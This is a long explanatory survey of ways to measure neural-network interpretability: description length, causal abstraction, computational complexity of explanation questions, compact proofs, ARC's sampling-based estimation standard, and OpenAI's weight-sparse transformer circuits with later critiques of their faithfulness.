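A decomposition may be short and still consist of parts that mean nothing to anyone. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add this cost explicitly. Their compositional description length is

cost of the wiring + cost of the parts + cost of interpreting the parts

The wiring is the diagram of how the parts connect. An explanation must also describe each part in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct its behaviour to within a chosen tolerance, so "a mathematical function" is too vague to count as a description.

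They calculate the first two quantities for a small model that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 inputs, using 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or connection in the diagram. As a single block, the model takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate parts for animal and colour, in which the animal part also feeds into the colour part, takes 1,824 bits. Without that connection, it takes 1,744.

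The direction of the change depends on the specific constants, although Gauderis and colleagues remark that the constants matter less than the direction. If each box or connection took 80 bits to describe, the single block would take 2,288 bits and the fully separated version 2,320, so the least informative diagram would be the shortest.

The effort of interpretation is harder to measure because it depends on the reader, and the paper does not measure it. Instead, it proposes choosing a code that gives short descriptions to parts people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones. The paper proves that if shorter descriptions in the code are always easier to interpret, compressing a model improves the explanation as a whole. But checking whether a code has this property requires finding out which parts people understand, for example with prediction tests like those in the previous section.

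### Translating a network into an algorithm

All these scores depend on the language in which the explanation is written. The problem gets worse when the explanation is an algorithm and someone has to specify which activations correspond to which steps.

The loan network is an easy case. None of its four neurons stands for debts or missed payments alone, but for every applicant

(A − B − C + D) / 2 = M − 2

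(A − B + C − D) / 2 = R − 0.4I

so two simple sums translate the neurons into the quantities that the rule list checks. For the applicant with one missed payment, the first sum is −1 and the second 0.3, which means that she is within the payment limit and over the debt limit.

Finding a quantity in the activations does not prove that the network uses it. Researchers test this with an approach called causal abstraction. They run the network on two inputs, translate the activations into quantities, replace one quantity in one run with its value from the other, translate back and let the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If it is high, they take the algorithm to be a good description of what the network does.

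Most researchers allow only linear translations, which are weighted sums like the two above. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, that activations in each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

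This is because every input produces a distinct pattern of activations. A sufficiently powerful translation can identify the input from the pattern, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and choose activations that make the network produce that output. The match is then perfect, but only because the translation carries out the algorithm itself.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one intermediate step checks the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet with a nonlinear translation, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before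 training, when their weights were random. A perfect score therefore did not show that the network had learned anything, as in the tests of automated labels on random transformers.

Two further results suggest how to tell a real match from an artificial one. First, linear translations scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Second, the learned nonlinear translation worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names missing from its training data, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names.

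### Several explanations of one network

Even without powerful translations, more than one explanation may pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

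Many different circuits reproduced the network's output without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps. Both algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. These explanations contradict one another because they describe different steps or put the same step in different neurons. A network with six hidden neurons may be unusual, but a larger one has far too many circuits for anyone to check them all.

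Choosing the shortest explanation can still leave a tie, depending on how operations are counted. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, and not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". If "and", "or" and "not" each count as one operation, the first takes four operations and the second five. If "and not" counts as a single operation, both take three.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict the network's output or control it could accept any explanation that works. Conflicting explanations matter more to an engineer who wants to know which mechanism is really there. For that case, Méloux and colleagues consider stricter criteria or several independent tests at once.

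### Counting the translation

An obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is that the translation is part of the explanation, so its length should count. The full cost would be

bits for the algorithm + bits for the translation + bits to correct the remaining errors

Gauderis and colleagues take this approach by counting the gap between a network's parts and the reader's concepts as part of the difficulty of interpreting the network. This works well for the loan network, where the translation consists of two short sums. In an untrained transformer, the translation itself has to contain the rule about names, so stating the rule separately should not shorten the explanation. Consistent with this, Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough as training went on.

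Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to weigh a translation's complexity against its accuracy. The same problem came up earlier with probes, small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed several remedies, including measuring a probe's description length, but according to Sutter and colleagues the question remains unsettled.

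Counting bits is also a poor way to judge which translations are simple in the relevant sense. A linear translation between lists of 1,024 numbers can have about a million parameters, and a small nonlinear network may have fewer. A code that still gives the linear translation the shorter description is built to favor linearity. That may be justified, but researchers were using these tests partly to learn whether networks store information linearly.

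Large differences in length are more reliable than small ones. Changing the description language adds at most a fixed number of bits, so no reasonable choice of language will make a decision tree with 50,000 arbitrary thresholds as short as the rule list. But a change of language could easily erase the difference between 1,744 and 1,824 bits. Length scores are therefore most useful for comparing descriptions of the same behaviour, in the same encoding and at the same error, with any dictionary or translation counted in the length. Even then, they don't measure how long it takes to get an answer from the explanation.

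## Scoring interpretability by the computation needed to answer questions about a model

Even a complete explanation of a model can leave some questions about it hard to answer, as with the hash function. Some researchers therefore measure interpretability by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model, such as what a refused loan applicant would have to change to be approved.

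Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use this idea to compare whole classes of models, such as all decision trees and all neural networks. One class is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering the question for its models is a problem of lower computational complexity. Complexity classes group problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem:

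- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.
- NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, although finding one may take far longer.
- Counting problems, which make up the class #P, ask how many solutions there are.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lie outside P, but most computer scientists believe it, and the results below assume it.

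### Three questions about a decision

Barceló and colleagues study models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. For a lender's model, their three main questions would be:

1. What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to flip this applicant's decision?
2. What is the smallest set of this applicant's inputs that fixes the decision, whatever the other inputs are?
3. If some inputs have fixed values, how many ways of filling in the others keep the decision at "approve"?

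| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest set that fixes the decision | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of ways to fill in the rest | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

(Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.)

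The questions are strictly harder to answer for networks than for the simpler models in five of the six comparisons. The exception is counting, which is equally hard for networks and linear models. This agrees with the common belief that networks are the least interpretable of the three. Trees and linear models can't be ranked overall, because each is easier for one question.

The second question is hard even for a single tree. The inputs on an applicant's path through the tree always fix the decision, but a smaller set may do so too. Suppose a tree first checks whether the applicant owns a home and then, on both branches, refuses anyone with more than two missed payments. A refused applicant's path uses both inputs, but the number of missed payments alone fixes the refusal. A computer can quickly check whether a given set of inputs fixes the decision by looking at the leaves that remain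 reachable, but there may be far too many sets to check.

The counting result is less serious for linear models than for networks. For linear models, a fast algorithm can get as close to the exact count as one likes, and exact counting is also fast if the weights are small whole numbers. Networks have no such approximation algorithm, and exact counting remains slow for them even with small whole-number weights.

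### An example with 30 inputs

Suppose the lender asks 30 yes/no questions, and a decision tree with 20 leaves refuses an applicant. To find the fewest answers that would have to change for the applicant to be approved, a computer counts how many of the applicant's answers differ from those on the path to each "approve" leaf, and takes the smallest count. This requires one check per "approve" leaf, and each check compares at most 19 answers.

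A linear model is just as easy. The computer ranks the inputs by how much changing each would raise the applicant's score, then changes them in that order until the decision flips.

No such shortcut works for every network. With 30 inputs, brute force means trying all 2³⁰ combinations of answers, about 1.07 billion, which takes 18 minutes on a computer that tries a million per second. Each further input doubles the number of combinations. With 100 inputs, a computer that tries a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

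Brute force is unnecessary if a small change is enough. There are only 4,525 ways to change at most three of 30 answers, and an applicant may not be able to change more than three. But with 1,000 inputs, there are more than 10²³ ways to change ten of them.

The questions in the table are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so the usual complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. To compare them, Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory that treats the number of changes as a separate quantity, which may be small even when the network is large. They proved that, for the first question, networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36. The proof limits the number of digits in the weights and relies on a further unproved assumption about complexity classes. It does not establish whether networks with 12 layers are less interpretable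 than networks with 6.

### Ensembles and additive models

Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability based on his own impressions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar verdict by proof for ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. For an ensemble of trees or linear models, finding the fewest changes is NP-complete, finding the smallest fixing set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and counting is #P-complete. All three problems are in the same complexity classes for a neural network, and they remain this hard for ensembles even when the individual models are tiny.

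Using fewer trees makes it easier to find the fewest changes to an input that would alter the prediction. Three trees with 20 leaves each have at most 8,000 combinations of leaves, and a computer can check them all. A hundred such trees have up to about 10¹³⁰. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed remains hard even with few trees, as it is for a single tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones if explanations matter.

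Two linear models are enough to make the questions hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Roughly speaking, one model can check that a sum is at least the target and the other that it is at most the target, so both checks pass only if the sum equals the target. The difficulty depends on the weights having many digits. If they are small whole numbers, a computer can tabulate every possible pair of totals and answer quickly.

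By this measure, an ensemble of neural networks is no harder to explain than a single network, for which the questions are already hard. Placing the networks side by side and adding a layer that counts their votes turns the ensemble into a single, larger network.

Additive models have one curve per input. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that the difficulty of answering such questions about these models depends on the inputs and on how the model computes its curves. To find the fewest changes or the smallest fixing set, a computer needs the lowest and highest value of each curve. These are easy to find if each input has a short list of possible values, for example if the software sorts ages into bands. For continuous inputs, they are also easy to find if the curves are splines, which are simple polynomials joined together. But if a neural network or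 a large set of trees computes each curve, finding even its lowest point can be hard.

Some questions are hard to answer even about the simplest additive models. One is whether a given input ever affects the decision when each input can take only a few values. An input with a small effect matters only if some combination of the other inputs brings the total close to the threshold, and searching for that combination resembles the subset-sum problem.

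When such questions are tractable, the answers can correct a reader's impression of the model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from credit data, in which someone looking at the model's curves might conclude that one input alone guarantees a positive decision, when small changes in either of two others could flip it. The paper's algorithm finds a smallest set of inputs that, if held constant, provably guarantees the decision against all changes to the other inputs up to a chosen size. It first ranks the inputs by analysing each curve separately, then finds the set by binary search on the ranked list. For 30 inputs, the search takes about five checks, whereas for an ordinary network the number of checks may grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

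### Finding circuits

Engineers also ask which parts of a network produce a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find a small circuit that gives the same output as the whole network when all the neurons outside the circuit are switched off. A network with 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ possible sets of neurons. The problem is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every possible input.

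The problem is hard even when the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can reliably come close to the smallest circuit, or find it with high probability. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also hard. But it is easy to find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another, because a computer can check each neuron separately.

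They propose a more modest target, a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. One can find such a circuit for a single input by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one removed. This circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

A well-known automated method by Conmy and colleagues works in a similar way, removing components one at a time when doing so barely affects the network's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think such methods have had mixed results because they are fast, and so probably cannot solve the hard problem in general. The circuits they find may include unnecessary parts, or match the network on the test inputs but not on others.

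### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every network in a class, but a particular network may still be easy to analyse. Some of the proofs use networks that simulate arbitrary logical formulas, and training may rarely produce networks like these.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not reproduce the network's behaviour. That evidence is indirect, because a badly designed method can also fail on an easy problem.

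Programs called SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, often work reasonably well in practice on other NP-complete problems, even though the worst cases are hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that one can translate the search for a circuit that works on a single input into a problem that a SAT solver can take. This translation is not possible for circuits that have to work on all inputs, unless common assumptions about complexity are wrong.

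A more basic drawback is that the definition can only be used to rate classes of models, not individual models. The four-neuron loan network belongs to the hardest class in the table, although an engineer can work out in minutes what would change any of its decisions. The tree with 100,000 leaves belongs to an easier class, because the work of finding the fewest changes that would alter a decision grows only in proportion to the number of leaves. Comparing two networks with the same architecture requires a different measure.

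### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a measure that applies to a single trained network. It uses proofs that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof has two scores, the amount of computation it takes and its tightness:

tightness = b / true accuracy

A person can prove a network's exact accuracy without understanding it by running it on every input, but this takes a very long time. Understanding the mechanism lets them rule out many cases at once, so it should make it possible to prove a tight bound on accuracy with little computation.

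They tested this on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention step and no blocks of neurons. The models learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers inspected the weights and found that a model puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most. They used this to construct 102 proof strategies, four of which are in the table.

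| What the proof checks | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Worst cases for separate parts of the model | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a simplified version of attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The second proof depends on a property of this architecture. To show that a model is right about the sequence 12, 7, 50, 30, the proof only needs to check sequences made only of 50, 30 and 12, or only of 50, 30 and 7. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof reduces the computation further by considering parts of the model separately and assuming the worst case for each. But the worst cases for different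 parts may never occur together, so its bound on accuracy is much looser.

The main finding is that shorter proofs seem to both require and provide more understanding. Gross and colleagues measure understanding by the number of unexplained dimensions, which are the quantities one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. Fewer unexplained dimensions mean more understanding. The brute-force proof has one for every combination of a sequence and a possible answer. In the table, the relationship seems clear only for large differences. For example, the last proof leaves half as many dimensions unexplained as the third but takes about twice as many operations.

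They also found that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Some of the short proofs treat attention as if it followed a single pattern in the weights. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models where this pattern was more dominant. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

The approach works poorly when small errors accumulate. Attention in these models involves multiplying several matrices, each of which can be approximated by a simpler one. In the actual model, the approximation errors mostly do not reinforce one another, but unless a proof shows why, its error bound has to allow for the case where they do. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing. Larger networks have many more steps at which this can happen, and Gross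 and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors stay small. They suggest replacing guarantees with estimates that are right in typical cases.

### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation that funded that project, has since adopted a standard based on such estimates. People usually estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. With N samples, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out, is the conjecture that an algorithm can do at least as well by using the network's structure. For every network, there should be an explanation, at most proportional in length to the network itself, with which the algorithm can estimate the average output under three conditions:

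- The time it takes is at most proportional to the time needed for N runs of the network.
- Its expected squared error is at most variance / N.
- It deduces the estimate from the network's structure and does not assume that the inputs it has tried are representative.

Suppose a program with 100 yes/no inputs outputs "yes" in 49% of cases. It takes about 10,000 random samples to distinguish this from 50%. If the explanation shows that only the first ten inputs matter, an algorithm can get the exact figure by running the program on all 1,024 combinations of those ten.

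The advantage can be much greater for rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but an algorithm given the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately with about a million runs.

An explanation could pass trivially by stating the average output, so the Center requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The third condition still lacks a formal definition, so whether an algorithm meets it is partly a matter of judgement. Even so, the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

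Squared error is also a weak test for very rare events, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out with the example of a combination lock. Suppose one combination in a million opens the lock. An estimate of zero for that probability has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². Sampling N random combinations gives an expected squared error of about 10⁻⁶ / N, so it does no better until N reaches a million. For any smaller N, an algorithm could meet the error limit by always answering zero, which is useless to someone worried about a rare disaster. Error relative to the true probability would be a better test for such events.

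The Center has met the standard for some networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate the distribution of activations at each layer without running the network on any input. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron turns negative values into zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the algorithm carries means, variances and more complicated statistics from one layer to the next.

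In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for networks of fixed depth and width n, the method can be faster than sampling by a factor of n when the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The method sometimes estimated an event's probability to within 30% of the true value when the event was a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect with similar computation.

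According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method gets worse faster than sampling as networks get deeper, and it often takes longer to run because nobody has optimised the code. It also depends on the weights being random, because the statistics it leaves out are small in a random network but can be important in a trained one. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that to handle trained networks, researchers would need tools that detect structure as training adds it to the weights and pass it to the estimator. Size is not the only obstacle, since the center's *AlgZoo* describes its models as uninterpreted even though they have fewer than 1,500 parameters.

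### Answers for computers and answers for people

The Center does not expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. The explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, since only an algorithm needs to use them. A network could therefore fully meet the sampling standard even if nobody understood how it worked.

The other measures have a milder form of this problem. A computer can find the fewest changes for a tree with 100,000 leaves almost instantly, but the lender's staff still cannot read the tree. The smallest set of pixels that determines an image model's output may contain hundreds of pixels and mean nothing to a person, even if a computer finds it quickly.

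An answer that is hard to find can still be easy to understand. If a long search shows that an applicant would have been approved with one fewer missed payment and a smaller loan, she can understand that immediately, and the lender can confirm it by running the network once. It is still hard to confirm that no smaller change would have been enough.

Barceló and colleagues present their results as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common beliefs about which models are readable, and do not claim to have found the right definition. The ranking of models in Slack and colleagues' experiments roughly fits the complexity results, but those models had at most five inputs. Five yes/no inputs have only 32 combinations, so worst-case complexity can hardly explain why people found the networks harder.

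Computational measures are most relevant when a computer will produce the explanations. For example, a bank that has to tell thousands of refused applicants what they could change to be approved needs a model for which software can find correct answers quickly, even if nobody at the bank reads the whole model.

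## What it costs to train a language model with small, readable circuits

Researchers can also train a network to be readable from the start and measure how much capability it loses as a result. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models that complete Python code. They forced most of each model's weights to be zero, then counted how many of the remaining connections the model needed for simple tasks.

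### Training with few connections

The loan network shows why fewer connections might help. Each of its four neurons takes in all three inputs, so none of them stands for debts or missed payments alone. Two neurons with fewer connections can make the same decisions:

P = R − 0.4I

Q = M − 2

As before, the network adds up the outputs and refuses the loan if the total is above zero. P is active only when the applicant is over the debt limit, and Q only when she has missed too many payments. The original network has 16 connections and this one has five, counting those to the total.

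A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and each position in that list is called a channel. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. A neuron with only a few connections cannot spread a concept across many channels.

After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations so that about one in four could be nonzero at any point.

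One part of the model stayed dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in the smallest models. The table is easy to read because each entry concerns a single pair of tokens, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs.

### Twenty tasks and a count of connections

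The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. It might have to close a string with a single or a double quote, close a list with one bracket or two, or tell from earlier lines whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes, such as a neuron or a point where a layer reads from a channel. A search procedure then chose which nodes to keep by minimising

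loss on the task + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The other nodes stayed frozen at their average activation over the training text. The search had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means that the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. (Guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69.) The researchers tuned the search separately for every model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time.

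They then counted the edges in each circuit, meaning the nonzero weights that connect its nodes, and combined the counts into a geometric mean:

circuit size = (e₁ × e₂ × … × e₂₀)^(1/20)

Using the geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score. Circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, whereas their ordinary average is 505. But halving the size of the smallest circuit also improves the score as much as halving the size of the largest, so the score can improve even if the circuits for the hardest tasks stay unreadable.

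### How the model closes a string

The clearest circuit closes strings with the right kind of quote. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening double quote and another to an opening single quote.
2. These neurons write to two channels. The first becomes positive for either kind of quote, which marks where the string began. The second becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
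3. When the string is about to end, an attention step finds the position marked in the first channel and copies the value of the second channel from there.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative value a single one.

The two neurons and the attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few other connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that somebody could work out the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

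### A predicted failure on long lists

The second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It first detects opening brackets. An attention step then averages this signal over all the text so far, which gives roughly

signal = opening brackets so far / tokens so far

A later attention step checks whether the signal is above a threshold. If it is, the model treats the list as nested and closes it with two brackets.

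Because the signal is an average, it shrinks as the list gets longer. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so its signal is 0.2 after ten tokens but only 0.05 after forty, the same as for a simple list with one bracket after twenty. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with one bracket too few. They tested lists of up to about 70 elements, and the model made this mistake on the longer ones, even with none of its nodes removed. They could also make the model close a simple list with one bracket too many by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above it.

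This meets Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, because knowing the mechanism let researchers predict behaviour on new inputs. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, possibly because they use the same kind of average, though other ways of counting brackets could fail there too.

The short description covers six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. It omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. The researchers think it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task.

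### Capability against circuit size

The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

To measure the reduction in capability, Gao and colleagues trained models of many sizes and plotted each one's circuit size against its loss on ordinary code. The plotted models have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and roughly 10 million to a billion parameters in total. Their circuits average about 500 to 4,000 edges, so the nine-edge string circuit, which the researchers tidied by hand, is much smaller than is typical.

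| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | worse | smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
| More training text | better | generally larger |

The first row shows the expected trade-off. The second is more surprising because the larger models improved on both counts. The researchers enlarged them by adding channels and neurons while keeping the number of layers the same. The same number of connections was then spread across more possible positions, so each neuron had fewer connections.

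Recording where a network's million connections are takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible positions, and about 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. If each weight takes another 16 bits, describing the smaller network in this code takes about 21 million bits and describing the larger one takes about 27 million, even though each task depends on fewer of the larger network's connections.

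### Whether bigger means less interpretable

According to OpenAI, bigger and sparser models were more capable and had simpler circuits. With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, models with more parameters were easier to interpret, which contradicts the claim that more parameters alone make a network harder to interpret.

The evidence supports the claim better if "bigger" means more connections in use. Among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights were more capable and had larger circuits. In a dense model, nearly every parameter is a connection in use, so adding parameters also adds connections. The study varied the two separately, so it cannot show what happens to a dense model as it grows.

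The result also covers a fixed list of tasks, such as closing strings and counting brackets. A more capable model does more things, and each of them needs an explanation, so smaller circuits for these tasks do not mean that an explanation of the whole model would be shorter.

### The price in computing time

Sparse language models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. The trade-off is milder on tabular data, where a readable model is often only slightly less accurate than a complex one.

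Much of the extra training time comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered across each matrix. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as all the others combined. Training also has to compute changes for the weights that are currently zero, because any of them might become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

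A note by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this "a terrible cost". It says the team puts up with having to train a new model because the circuits come out so clean.

Training these models is expensive, and the researchers also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but do not expect the method to produce readable models as capable as the most advanced ones.

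They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together, with small translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The models had four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

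### What circuit size leaves out

Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. Even in the sparse models, a concept may be spread over several nodes that also have other functions, especially on harder tasks. How strongly a node activates can also matter, in which case an explanation has to cover the strength of the activation as well as when it occurs.

The researchers tested this by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. The results were noisy, but the restriction generally harmed circuits less in models with more nonzero weights. Sparser models were therefore harder to explain by this measure, although their circuits were smaller. Increasing a model's total size improved both measures.

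The tasks are another limitation, because the researchers wrote all 20 themselves and each has only two possible answers and a simple rule. More complex behaviour in a more capable model might need circuits too large to read, and Gao and colleagues accept that some of it may have no simple description.

### Circuits that the model may not use

A small circuit may perform a task in a different way from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and pruned them in almost the same way. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and only some did on the third. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found four signs that they were unfaithful to the full model.

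- **A nonsense task.** The circuit had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" after a female name and with "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned this. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.
- **Missing attention.** To choose the pronoun, the full model paid strong attention to the name. The circuit paid equal attention to every word, and worked only because its remaining nodes hardly responded to anything except names.
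- **Changed roles.** One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found this wrong rule. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it cannot have been relying on it.

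Pruning can produce such circuits because it rewards small size and low loss, neither of which guarantees faithfulness. The search chooses among thousands of nodes, so it can remove a set whose effects happen to cancel in a useful way. The model also rescales its activations before the final prediction, which can turn a faint signal from a few nodes into a confident answer. When Drori held the scale at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another.

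The criticism applies less directly to the original study. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits in these models, while Gao and colleagues froze removed nodes at their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have been more faithful, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. The prediction about long lists also held in the full OpenAI model, which is evidence that the bracket circuit captured something real about that model. But the 16-fold difference depends on pruning throughout, so someone would have to measure it again with a more faithful method.

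Gao and colleagues had reported that their circuits fell short of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from other text instead of with the average. A commenter on Drori's post proposes a test in which an opponent switches back on whichever removed nodes would do the most damage, and a faithful circuit should still work. Braun and colleagues set a similar requirement for splitting up weights.

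Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

### Explaining single weights

Another way to test sparse models is to check when each weight matters, without looking for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to try to describe those places, using conditions such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

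To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired, a share they call recovery. They then restored it everywhere else instead, and call the share repaired in that case the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A perfect description has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, so it scores 1. A function that applied to a random 40% of positions would repair about 40% of the damage, and the remaining positions would repair about 60%, so the function would score about 0.4. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

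| Model | Interpretable on new text | Reliably so over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17% | 10% |
| Drori's dense model | 9% | 1.5% |
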